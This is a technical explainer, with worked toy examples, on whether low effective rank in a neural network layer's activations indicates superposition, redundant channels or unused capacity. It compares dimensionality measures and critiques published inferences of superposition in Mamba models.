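# Whether low effective rank in a layer's activations implies superposition, redundancy or unused capacity

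## What are effective rank, redundancy, unused capacity and superposition?

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called its activation vector. Each entry in the list is a channel. Depending on the network, a channel is a neuron, a feature map (the grid of responses that one filter gives across an image) or a coordinate of the residual stream, the running total to which the layers of a language model add their outputs. The activations of a layer with 4,096 channels could vary in 4,096 independent directions. In many trained layers they vary appreciably in far fewer, and effective rank is a common measure of how many.

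A layer's activations can have low effective rank for several reasons. The channels may repeat one another (redundancy), the layer may be wider than its task needs (unused capacity), or the network may have packed many properties of the input, called features, into a few shared directions (superposition). More than one of these can be true of the same layer, because effective rank describes the size of the space the layer uses, while superposition concerns how many features lie inside that space.

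### From activations to a spectrum

Running n inputs through the network and recording one layer's activation vector for each gives a matrix A, with one row per input and one column per channel. We then centre A by subtracting each column's mean. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the spread of text embeddings, notes that the mean direction dominates the spectrum of uncentred data. Without centring, a layer whose activations cluster around a point far from zero would look almost one-dimensional, even if they varied in many directions around that point.

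The covariance matrix C = AᵀA/n has the variance of each channel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of channels everywhere else. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. These principal directions are the eigenvectors of C. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along them, and together they form the layer's spectrum. The directions with appreciable variance span the used subspace.

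Principal directions don't have to line up with individual channels. If two channels always rise and fall by the same amount, their activations vary only along the diagonal between their axes.

Effective rank uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the centred matrix. These carry the same information as the eigenvalues λₖ, since σₖ = √(nλₖ). Each singular value is √n times the standard deviation of the activations along the corresponding principal direction.

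### Counting the directions in use

The obvious count is the ordinary rank, the number of singular values above zero. It works badly on real data, because noise puts a little variance into every direction and the rank then comes out at the full width. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded version. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the shares add up to 1. Take the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is larger the more even they are, and exponentiate it:

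$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is ln k and the effective rank is exactly k. If the k values are unequal, the effective rank is lower than k. Del Giudice (2020) describes the result of such measures as an equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. An effective rank of 50 therefore means that the spectrum is as spread out as 50 equal directions would be, though more than 50 directions may be active.

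The participation ratio has the same purpose and works from the eigenvalues:

$$\text{participation ratio}=\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call the participation ratio a soft count. It equals D when there are D equal eigenvalues, and adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes it, whereas the ordinary rank would rise to D + 1. It also equals r/(1 + v²), where r is the rank and v is the standard deviation of the nonzero eigenvalues divided by their mean. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) interprets this as the rank with a penalty for uneven eigenvalues. That paper also calls the participation ratio "effective rank", so it is worth checking the formula before comparing figures from different papers.

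A cruder but still common method is to count the leading principal directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, such as 95%. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses the participation ratio instead because that share is arbitrary.

Two small layers, each with four uncorrelated channels, illustrate the differences. In the even layer, all four channels have a standard deviation of 1. In the uneven layer, the standard deviations are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

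| Measure | Even layer | Uneven layer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 4 | 2.2 |
| Same entropy formula, applied to variances | 4 | 1.2 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.06 |
| Directions needed for 95% of variance | 4 | 1 |
| Directions needed for 99% of variance | 4 | 3 |

For the uneven layer, the standard deviations sum to 1.3, so the shares are 0.77, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.077. Their entropy is 0.79, which gives an effective rank of exp(0.79), or about 2.2. The participation ratio uses the variances, which are 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and equals 1.03²/1.0003, or 1.06.

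All the measures agree on the even layer, but on the uneven one they range from 1 to 3. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* attributes quantitative disagreements of this kind to the entropy's greater sensitivity to a long tail of small eigenvalues. In this example, however, most of the gap arises because effective rank on activations uses standard deviations while the participation ratio uses variances, so a standard deviation of 0.1 enters the participation ratio as 0.01. Roy and Vetterli illustrate effective rank on a 4×4 correlation matrix for four quantities in a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposites. At ρ = 0 the effective rank of that matrix is 4; at ρ = 0.9 it is about 1.5, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Activations with exactly the ρ = 0.9 correlations would have an effective rank of about 2.6 if it were computed from the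 singular values of A. Both values are correct, and they differ because the same formula is applied to two different matrices.

Suppose the uneven layer's first channel is +1 or −1, equally often, depending on some property of the input. Each of the other three channels is 0 except on one input in a hundred, when it is 1 because a rare property is present. Each of these three channels has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The layer then holds four features, each on its own channel, orthogonal to the others and readable without error. The effective rank is only 2.2 because rare features contribute little variance, and every measure in the table is based on variance.

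To compare layers of different widths, researchers divide effective rank by the number of channels. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, call this the fraction of effective rank, or "rank ratio" for short. It is 1 for the even layer and 0.55 for the uneven one. It can't exceed 1, because Roy and Vetterli proved that effective rank never exceeds ordinary rank, and the ordinary rank of A is at most its number of columns. The rank ratio is easy to confuse with the number of features per channel, which can exceed 1.

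### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a dog in the picture". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote with the third in mind but were not strongly committed to it. There is still no agreed definition, which makes features hard to count.

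The format is easier to state. Feature i has a direction wᵢ in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value fᵢ of its feature on the current input:

$$h=\sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

The value fᵢ can be any function of the input, however nonlinear, but the activations are a linear function of the feature values. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks represent high-level properties this way, and the usual definition of superposition assumes it.

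### Redundant channels and unused capacity

A channel is redundant if you can predict its value from the other channels because they carry the same information. In the simplest two-channel example, both channels equal the same feature value x, so all the variance lies on the diagonal and the effective rank is 1. If x has a standard deviation of 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to one channel raises the effective rank to about 1.2.

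Researchers define redundancy in different ways. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) groups neurons by the correlation of their activations over many words and treats a high absolute correlation as a sign that two neurons encode very similar information. This method finds copies, but it would largely miss a neuron that equals the sum of two independent neurons with equal variance, because its correlation with each is only 0.71 even though the two together predict it perfectly. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) calls a group of neurons a clone if a linear fit from it reconstructs the full layer almost perfectly. Clones differ from one another by uncorrelated noise, and they are not necessarily waste, because averaging two of them halves the variance of that noise.

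Unused capacity means channels or directions that the task does not need, and that can be removed without hurting performance. Suppose again that a layer has two channels, but now one carries the needed feature and the other is always zero. The effective rank is 1, the same as for the two copies. If the unused channel instead carries random values with the same variance as the first, and the next layer ignores them, the effective rank rises to 2 even though the layer's useful content has not changed. Unused capacity therefore lowers effective rank only if the unused directions also have low variance.

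How much capacity a network needs depends on its task, so the clearest demonstrations of unused capacity use tasks whose difficulty is set in advance. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026), a student network learns to imitate a teacher network of known width. Once the student is at least as wide as the teacher, a limited number of leading directions in its parameters brings it close to its final performance, and further directions add less and less. These directions are in the weights, not the activations, so the result bears on unused capacity and only indirectly on effective rank.

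It makes sense to measure unused capacity, redundancy and dimensionality separately, because none of them determines the other two. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) does this for the hidden layer of a small network. It measures unused capacity by the fraction of dead neurons, redundancy by the mean absolute correlation between neurons, and dimensionality by a normalised effective rank.

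### Superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions for a set of features with known directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts this definition.

- Overlap: every feature in the set has a direction that is not at right angles to the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
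- Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning a function from the activation vector back to feature values, reconstructs every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance. The score is R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, and it must reach 1 − ε.

The standard example is three features in two channels. Their directions are unit vectors in the plane at 120° to each other, so the inner product of any two is −½, and feature values are zero or positive. If only the first feature is active, with value t, reading along its own direction gives t. Reading along either of the other directions gives −t/2, a false signal called interference that is caused by the overlap. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference, and the decoder recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, however, their directions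 cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. The arrangement is useful when features are sparse, meaning they are rarely active together.

Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" for the case of more features than dimensions, where features must overlap because a d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. The two-part definition is slightly wider, since two features at 80° in a plane also satisfy it. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions therefore also requires counting the recoverable features.

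How well features can be recovered from activations depends heavily on the decoder. In the smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work through, a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A non-linear decoder can take the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second. It makes errors only when both features are on, so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues use the term non-linear superposition for cases like this, where accurate recovery needs a non-linear decoder. In linear superposition a linear decoder is enough, which can happen if the features are so strongly correlated that their joint variation fits into the available dimensions.

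When both channels of a two-channel layer hold the same number h, the layer has an effective rank of 1. Its channels are redundant because the second is a copy of the first, and it also has two features in superposition.

### Polysemantic channels

A polysemantic channel responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such channels, but a rotation can produce them without superposition, so the two phenomena are distinct, although people sometimes treat them as one. Suppose two channels carry one feature each, f₁ and f₂. After a 45° rotation, the channels carry (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each responds to both features. There is still no superposition, because the feature directions remain at right angles and so fail the overlap condition. Rotating back restores the original code exactly.

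Roy and Vetterli proved that rotations do not change effective rank. Effective rank therefore gives no information about whether channels are polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues point out that activation functions acting on each channel separately give features a reason to line up with the channel axes. Nothing in the residual stream favours its axes in this way, so we should expect its channels to mix features. Even where the axes are favoured, channels can mix features when there are enough dimensions to keep them separate. Shi and colleagues review models with at least as many dimensions as features, in which random initialisation puts several features on one neuron and regularisation (a training penalty, here one that favours sparse activity) keeps them there.

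### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The feature directions in a trained network aren't known in advance, and two tools are often used to look for them. One is a probe, a small model, usually linear, that is trained on labelled examples to read one named feature from the activations. A successful linear probe shows that the feature can be read from the layer, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make large families of functions linearly readable. A poor score doesn't prove that the feature is absent, because the layer may encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. In the one-number example above, a linear probe's R² cannot exceed ½ for a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

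A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, typically many times more directions than the layer has channels. It reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimizes reconstruction error while keeping the number of nonzero coefficients small, either through a penalty or, in the TopK version that Wang and colleagues use, by setting all but the k largest coefficients to zero. Each dictionary direction is a candidate feature that a person can inspect by looking at the inputs that activate it.

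The word "candidate" is needed because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size before training. Shi and colleagues cite a caution from the release of Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models: many entries probably overlap, and a dictionary with 30 million entries would not show that the model has 30 million features.

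## Does a low effective rank imply superposition?

A low effective rank does not imply superposition or rule it out. Effective rank measures only how many directions the activations vary in, and to infer superposition you also need to know how many features the layer represents.

### The missing feature count

Put as strongly as possible, the argument for the inference goes like this:

1. The layer's activations vary in only r directions.
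2. The layer represents more than r features, each with its own direction.
3. An r-dimensional space has room for only r directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features must overlap.

If the features are also recoverable, the layer has superposition. The conclusion in step 3 follows from linear algebra. As long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, every feature direction must lie in the space where the activations vary, because a direction pointing out of that space would add variance outside it.

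Shi and colleagues point out that having more features than dimensions guarantees only that at least one pair overlaps, while the definition of superposition requires every feature in the set to overlap another. For example, if there are four features in three dimensions, three could lie in a plane at 120° to each other, with the fourth at right angles to that plane. Only the three in the plane would then be in superposition.

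The serious problem is step 2. In a noise-free layer, the r you get from the spectrum is the minimum number of features, because k features can't span more than k dimensions. Superposition depends on whether there are more than r features, which you can't tell from the spectrum.

It is reasonable to guess that a language model as a whole represents more than 100 features, since it handles thousands of topics, names and grammatical patterns. But this doesn't show that a layer with 100 used directions holds more than 100 features. A single layer need not carry everything the model can represent, and the spectrum reflects only the inputs run through it. A layer that represents few features also varies in few directions, so a low effective rank is, if anything, a reason to check whether the layer holds that many.

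A low rank does reduce the number of features you would have to find to show superposition. If a 768-channel layer varies in all 768 directions, you need 769 features before some must overlap, but if it varies in only 100, you need 101.

This works only when r counts every direction that carries a feature, however little variance that direction has, and effective rank is usually smaller than that count. The uneven layer in the previous section had an effective rank of 2.2 and four features at right angles to each other. Someone comparing these two numbers would wrongly conclude that the features overlap.

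### The inference in published work

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) infer superposition from low effective dimensionality in Mamba, a family of language models that carry information through a text in a fixed-size recurrent state. Most of their interpretability work uses Mamba-130M, which has 768-dimensional activations. In an appendix on polysemanticity, they report an "effective dimensionality" of 0.189, which they describe as much lower than the hidden size. They conclude that Mamba fits "a larger number of features" into a "limited subset of dimensions" and count this compression as support for the superposition hypothesis.

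A count of directions can't be below 1, so 0.189 is presumably a fraction of the width, or about 145 of 768 dimensions. That would support the phrase "limited subset of dimensions" but not "a larger number of features", because 145 orthogonal features would also fill 145 dimensions.

The paper's feature extraction doesn't supply the missing count either. Unlike most sparse autoencoders, the one Mohan and colleagues train is meant as a compact summary. It compresses the 768 dimensions to 230 latents (the autoencoder's internal values), and they then fit a dictionary of 512 entries to those latents. Even if all 512 entries were distinct and recoverable features, 512 is less than 768, so this dictionary could not have shown that the model holds more features than it has dimensions. They also report that only 18.75% of the features were active, which would be 96 entries if the percentage is of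 the 512.

The same appendix gives a mean interference score of 0.58, which Mohan and colleagues interpret as mild superposition. This is more relevant evidence than the dimensionality, because overlap between feature directions is one of the two conditions in the definition. However, two dictionary entries for the same feature overlap almost completely, which would raise the mean even if the model had no superposition. The other condition, that a decoder can recover the features, needs a separate test. Mamba may well have superposition, but the figure of 0.189 is not evidence of it.

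The paper also lists an "effective rank" for each layer, which is easy to confuse with the 0.189. This rank comes from a decomposition of the model's parameters and ranges from 5.85 to 7.59. It is highest at layer 20, which Mohan and colleagues identify as the model's information bottleneck. The paper therefore presents both low dimensionality and high effective rank as signs of compression, which is another reason not to attach a fixed meaning to either.

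Shi and colleagues describe a related argument from biology. Kendiukhov (2026) extracted 82,525 latents from one model of single-cell data and 24,527 from another, and found almost none of them among the leading singular vectors of the activations. Kendiukhov took this as evidence of superposition. This argument at least starts from a list of candidate features, but the length of that list depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

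However, the mismatch between the features and the singular vectors adds little evidence of superposition, because features can be absent from the leading singular vectors without overlapping. If four perpendicular features have equal variance, any four perpendicular directions in the space they span are equally valid principal directions, so principal component analysis need not return the features themselves. If the variances are unequal, rare features tend to have the smallest variances and be missing from the leading vectors.

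### Three layers with the same spectrum

Three small layers show how little we can infer from the spectrum about superposition, redundancy or unused capacity. Each layer has eight channels, and its covariance matrix has four eigenvalues of 1 and four of 0. Each therefore has an effective rank of 4, a participation ratio of 4 and a rank ratio of 0.5.

| Layer | Features | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
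| Packed | 12, each with variance 1/3 | Spread evenly over four dimensions |
| Copied | 4, each with variance 1/2 | Each feature on two channels |
| Half-silent | 4, each with variance 1 | Each feature on one channel, other four channels constant |

The packed layer has twelve feature directions, built from four perpendicular axes e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ in the space of activations. Each of the six pairs of axes (eᵢ, eⱼ) provides two directions, (eᵢ + eⱼ)/√2 and (eᵢ − eⱼ)/√2. Each direction is perpendicular to three of the others and has an inner product of ½ or −½ with the other eight.

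Mathematicians call such an evenly spread set of unit vectors a tight frame. (Why training might produce one is a matter for the next section.) Let W be the 4×12 matrix with these directions as its columns, written in terms of the four axes. Each axis contributes to six of the twelve directions with a squared weight of ½, which adds up to 3, and the plus and minus signs cancel the cross terms. Hence WWᵀ = 3I, where I is the identity matrix. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/3, the covariance matrix in these four dimensions is

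$$\tfrac13\,WW^{\top}=\tfrac13\cdot 3I=I,$$

which has four eigenvalues of 1.

The layer must also meet the recoverability condition. Suppose the features are independent, and each equals 18.3 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, which gives it the required variance of 1/3. When only one feature is active, the activation vector points along that feature's direction, so a decoder can identify which of the twelve it is. The decoder makes mistakes only when several features are active together, which is rare enough that its R² is above 0.98 for every feature. All twelve features are therefore in superposition.

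A linear decoder does much worse. According to Shi and colleagues, when d uncorrelated features of equal variance are represented in m dimensions, any linear decoder leaves at least (d − m)/d of the total variance unexplained. Here that fraction is 8/12, so the average R² can't exceed 1/3.

In the copied layer, two channels both hold the feature value f. Rotating the pair by 45° replaces their values with

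$$\left(\frac{f+f}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{f-f}{\sqrt2}\right)=\left(\sqrt2\,f,\ 0\right).$$

One channel now has variance 2 × ½ = 1 and the other is silent. Rotating all four pairs this way turns the copied layer into the half-silent layer. The two layers therefore differ only in how the channel axes are oriented relative to the features. Effective rank doesn't change under rotation, so it can't distinguish them.

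The full covariance matrix distinguishes the copied layer, which has four pairs of channels with a correlation of 1, from the half-silent layer, which has four rows of zeros. But it doesn't reveal the packed layer. If we place the packed layer's four axes along the first four channels, its covariance matrix is identical to that of the half-silent layer. If we place each axis along the diagonal between two channels, the matrix is identical to that of the copied layer. In each case, channel correlations, principal components and every other quantity computed from the covariance matrix are the same for both layers, although the packed layer holds twelve features and the other holds four.

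More than one of the explanations can be true at once, as in the two-channel example of the previous section. If the packed layer's axes lie along four of its channels, it has superposition and four silent channels. If they lie along the diagonals, it has superposition and every channel has an exact copy.

Equal eigenvalues keep the arithmetic simple, but the result also holds for unequal ones. Any covariance matrix C with four nonzero eigenvalues can come from four uncorrelated features that don't overlap, one along each principal direction with the matching variance. The same C can come from twelve features if we stretch or shrink the packed layer along each principal direction until its variance there matches. This scaling is reversible, so the lookup decoder still works once we undo it. This works for any number of nonzero eigenvalues, so for any spectrum we can construct one layer with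 superposition and one without it.

### Channels or used dimensions?

Even if we have a feature count, we still have to decide what to compare it with, and that choice can reverse our conclusion about superposition.

Six features can occupy four dimensions of an eight-channel layer if they form two triangles in planes at right angles to each other. Each triangle is the arrangement from the previous section, three directions 120° apart in a plane. If each feature has a variance of 2/3, the spectrum is the same as in the three layers above. Every feature overlaps the other two in its triangle, but a ReLU decoder recovers all six exactly as long as no more than one feature in each triangle is active.

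The layer has 0.75 features per channel, which suggests that it doesn't need superposition, but it has 1.5 features per used dimension, so some features must overlap. It has enough channels to give every feature its own direction, but its activations stay in a space too small for that. A narrower earlier layer, for example, could cause this.

A quantity known as feature capacity makes the difference precise. Shi and colleagues attribute it to Scherlis and colleagues (2022) and show that it equals a measure that Elhage and colleagues had introduced as feature dimensionality. For a feature with direction wᵢ it is

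$$C_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2},$$

where the sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. The capacity is 1 if the feature is at right angles to all the others, and lower if it overlaps any of them. In a triangle it is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or 2/3.

The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions the feature directions span, which can't exceed the number of channels. For the six features, the total is exactly 4, the number of used dimensions. If we knew only that there were six features and four used dimensions, we could conclude that some features must overlap, since six features without overlap would each have a capacity of 1, for a total of 6. We couldn't conclude this if we knew only that there were six features and eight channels, because six perpendicular features can fit in eight channels.

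Shi and colleagues define packing degree as the largest number of features that meet both conditions for superposition, divided by the layer's width (its number of channels). It is 0.75 for the two triangles, although all six features are in superposition, so a value below 1 doesn't rule out superposition. A value above 1 shows that the layer holds more recoverable features than could fit in it if they were all perpendicular to one another.

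The table compares the two ratios for each example. The last row uses all 512 entries in Mohan and colleagues' dictionary, so it gives the most that dictionary could have shown. It also assumes that 0.189 means 145 used dimensions.

| Layer | Features | Per channel | Per used dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | 12 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two triangles | 6 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Copied | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half-silent | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
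| Mamba dictionary | At most 512 | At most 0.67 | At most 3.5 |

The Mamba dictionary was large enough in principle to reveal superposition by the second ratio. Showing superposition would have required at least 146 distinct features with directions in the 768-dimensional space, plus evidence that a decoder can recover them. If only 96 entries were active, there were 0.66 active entries per used dimension, and neither ratio requires the features to overlap.

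Dividing the number of features by the number of channels shows whether a layer has run out of channels, while dividing by the number of used dimensions shows whether its features must overlap. In real data, the number of used dimensions depends on the cutoff between small variance and noise, so it helps to state the cutoff along with the ratio. Effective rank is not a safe substitute for the number of used dimensions because, as noted earlier, it can be lower than the number of perpendicular features.

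### Could a better formula count features?

A layer with N channels has N eigenvalues, so a count of how many matter can't exceed N. This limits the usual functions of the spectrum that might do better than effective rank.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe a family of such counts called Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure how many species an ecosystem effectively has. Given shares p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1, the Hill number of order q is

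$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At q = 0 the Hill number is the number of nonzero shares. As q approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of the entropy, which is the effective rank if the shares come from the singular values. At q = 2, with shares taken from the eigenvalues, it is the participation ratio. A larger q gives less weight to small shares. For any q, the maximum is n, reached when all n shares are equal. So no Hill number computed from the spectrum of an eight-channel layer can exceed 8, even though the packed layer has twelve features.

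Bereska and colleagues note that effective rank and participation ratio count significant dimensions and don't directly measure how many features a layer compresses into its neurons. Their measure applies the entropy formula to the entries of an SAE dictionary, and these entries can outnumber the channels.

Formulas outside this family have the same problem, because the packed layer and the half-silent layer have the same eigenvalues. A function of those eight eigenvalues could return 12 for the packed layer, but it would then also return 12 for the half-silent layer, where 12 is wrong.

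The activations contain more information than their covariance matrix. In the packed layer, nearly all the nonzero activation vectors lie along one of twelve rays. If the half-silent layer's four features follow independent normal distributions, its activations form a round cloud in four dimensions, and a plot would distinguish the two layers. This raises the question of whether a test that uses the full activations, but nothing else, could prove that a layer holds more features than dimensions.

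Elhage and colleagues posed this question in 2022. In their review of the field's open problems, Shi and colleagues classify it as "reformulated", rather than solved or open, because it has no definite answer until somebody specifies a list of features, a tolerance for recovery errors and a class of decoders. Once these are specified, the packing degree shows whether the list contains more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions.

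All three choices can change the answer. The earlier example of a single number h = f₁ − f₂, which stores two rare features, shows this for decoders and tolerances. Its packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed and the features are rare enough, but 0 if only linear decoders are allowed and the tolerance is below ½. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the best R² any decoder can reach is just under 0.95, so the two features are in superposition at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05.

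The choice of feature list matters most, because it can change whether a layer counts as having superposition even when the activations stay the same. If the packed layer's axes lie along its first four channels, the layer can also be described by a different list of four features, each defined as the value of one of these channels. This list is legitimate if a feature can be any function of the input. It reproduces every activation vector exactly, and its four directions are at right angles, so under this list the layer has no superposition.

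If we assume that a network's features are sparse and independent, the activations favour the twelve-feature description over the four channels. The twelve features are independent, and each is active on one input in a thousand. The four channel values are uncorrelated but not independent, because each of the twelve features makes two channels active at once. Training a sparse autoencoder relies on the sparsity part of this assumption. The assumption is plausible for many properties of text and images, but researchers have to make it themselves rather than infer it from the activations. Recorded activations alone also can't show that the network actually uses the twelve features.

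## What does superposition do to effective rank?

In its textbook form, superposition gives a layer the highest effective rank it can have. Many features have similar variance, and their directions are spread out to keep interference low, so the activations vary equally in every direction. When a layer with superposition has a low effective rank, it is often because some features contribute far more variance than others or because the features are correlated.

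### From features to the spectrum

Suppose a layer with m channels represents d features. Writing the feature directions as the columns of an m×d matrix W turns the sum of scaled directions into h = Wf, where f is the list of feature values. Subtracting the means gives h − h̄ = W(f − f̄), so the covariance matrix of the activations is

$$C=\mathbb E\big[(h-\bar h)(h-\bar h)^\top\big]=W\,\Sigma_f\,W^\top.$$

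Here Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the features. Shi and colleagues also allow for a residual, such as noise, that is independent of the features. C then has a second term, the covariance of the residual.

The spectrum therefore depends on the geometry of the directions (W) and on how the feature values vary (Σ_f). If the features are uncorrelated and feature i has variance vᵢ, the formula becomes

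$$C=\sum_i v_i\,w_i w_i^\top.$$

Each feature then adds variance along its own direction and none at right angles to it.

### Why evenly spread features give a flat spectrum

Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with variance v and a direction of length 1. Then C = vWWᵀ, so we need only the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ of the frame operator WWᵀ. Let Q be the total overlap, the sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over all ordered pairs of different features.

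The eigenvalues add up to d, because each of the d directions has length 1. Their squares add up to d + Q. This is because WWᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as WᵀW, whose entries are the inner products of the feature directions: d ones on the diagonal, and off-diagonal entries whose squares add up to Q. The participation ratio of the activations is therefore

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}=\frac{d^2}{d+Q}.$$

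The variance v cancels. For a fixed number of features, more overlap means a lower participation ratio.

The participation ratio can't exceed m, and rearranging d²/(d + Q) ≤ m gives

$$Q\;\ge\;\frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

This is the lower bound on interference that Shi and colleagues take from frame theory. Q reaches the bound only when the participation ratio reaches m, which requires all m eigenvalues to equal d/m. The directions then form a tight frame, the evenly spread arrangement used for the packed layer in the previous section. So when features outnumber channels, the arrangement with the least total overlap has a flat spectrum, an effective rank of m and a rank ratio of 1.

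With 1,000 features in 100 channels, Q is at least 9,000, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.095 for a typical pair. The rank ratio is 1. A layer of the same width with 50 perpendicular features of equal variance has no superposition, but its rank ratio is 0.5.

The arrangement doesn't have to be perfect. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so 1,000 random directions in 100 channels give a Q of about 9,990, a participation ratio of about 91 and an effective rank of about 99.

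Interference causes errors, so training can favour such arrangements. Shi and colleagues show that when a linear decoder reads each mean-zero feature along the feature's own direction, its expected squared error is vQ, which a tight frame minimises. A ReLU changes the calculation because it removes negative interference, but even spacing still helps. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies features that are either on or off and a decoder with a ReLU. It proves that the decoder very probably identifies exactly which features are on if the directions are nearly a tight frame, no two of them overlap much, and the average number of features on at once is at most of order m/log d. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so recoverable features can also have an uneven spectrum.

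The best evidence on what training produces comes from toy models. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 small networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each had 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and the features ranged from always active to active on 1% of inputs. In almost every run, the feature capacities added up to nearly the number of hidden dimensions, the maximum possible. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the sum equals this maximum, the features divide into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame in its subspace.

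The groups can have different eigenvalues, so the whole spectrum is not always flat. In their illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ are 1.5 and 1.5 for the plane and 2 for the axis, each equal to the number of features per dimension in that group. If all five features were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the effective rank would be 2.99 out of 3.

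Other shapes barely change this result. The shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models range from 4/3 features per dimension for a tetrahedron to 8/3 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°). If the features have equal variance and their directions have length 1, any mixture of these shapes has a participation ratio of at least 8/9 of the number of dimensions.

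### Rare features add little variance

Features in real networks don't have equal variance. A feature that takes the value a with probability p, and 0 otherwise, has variance

$$p(1-p)\,a^2.$$

A feature of size 2 that is active half the time has a variance of 1. A feature of size 1 that is active on one input in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001, and it would need a size of about 32 to reach a variance of 1.

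Suppose a layer has 100 channels and 1,000 features. Ten features are dense, meaning they are often active. Each has a variance of 1 and its own channel. The other 990 are sparse, each with a size of 1 and a variance of 0.001, and they form a tight frame in the remaining 90 dimensions.

Each of those 90 dimensions has a variance of 990 × 0.001/90 = 0.011. The spectrum therefore consists of ten eigenvalues of 1 and ninety of 0.011. Leaving out a common factor that cancels, the singular values are 1 and √0.011 = 0.105. They add up to 19.4, and the effective rank is

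$$\exp\Big(\ln 19.4+\tfrac{9.4}{19.4}\ln\tfrac{1}{0.105}\Big)\approx 58.$$

The sparse features are in superposition, with 11 per dimension. On average, only about one is active per input. The activation vector determines which features are active as long as no more than 45 are active at once and any 90 of the 990 feature directions are linearly independent.

The table compares this layer with three variants.

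| Features in the layer | Effective rank | Same formula on variances | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dense only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 dense, 990 active once in 1,000 inputs | 58 | 16.5 | 12 |
| 10 dense, 990 active once in 10,000 inputs | 28 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 with equal variance, evenly spread | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adding 990 features raises the participation ratio only from 10 to 12. Effective rank rises more because it uses standard deviations rather than variances. But it drops from 58 to 28 when the same features become ten times rarer, even though their number and directions haven't changed.

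Superposition works when features are rarely active. Rare activation also keeps a feature's variance small, so the features best suited to superposition tend to contribute least to the spectrum.

A layer with low effective rank can have all its superposition in the directions with low variance. In this example, the ten directions with high variance hold one feature each, and the other ninety hold 990 features in superposition. Someone who kept just enough principal directions to explain 90% of the variance would keep the ten dense features and discard the other 990.

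### Gaussian noise with the same spectrum

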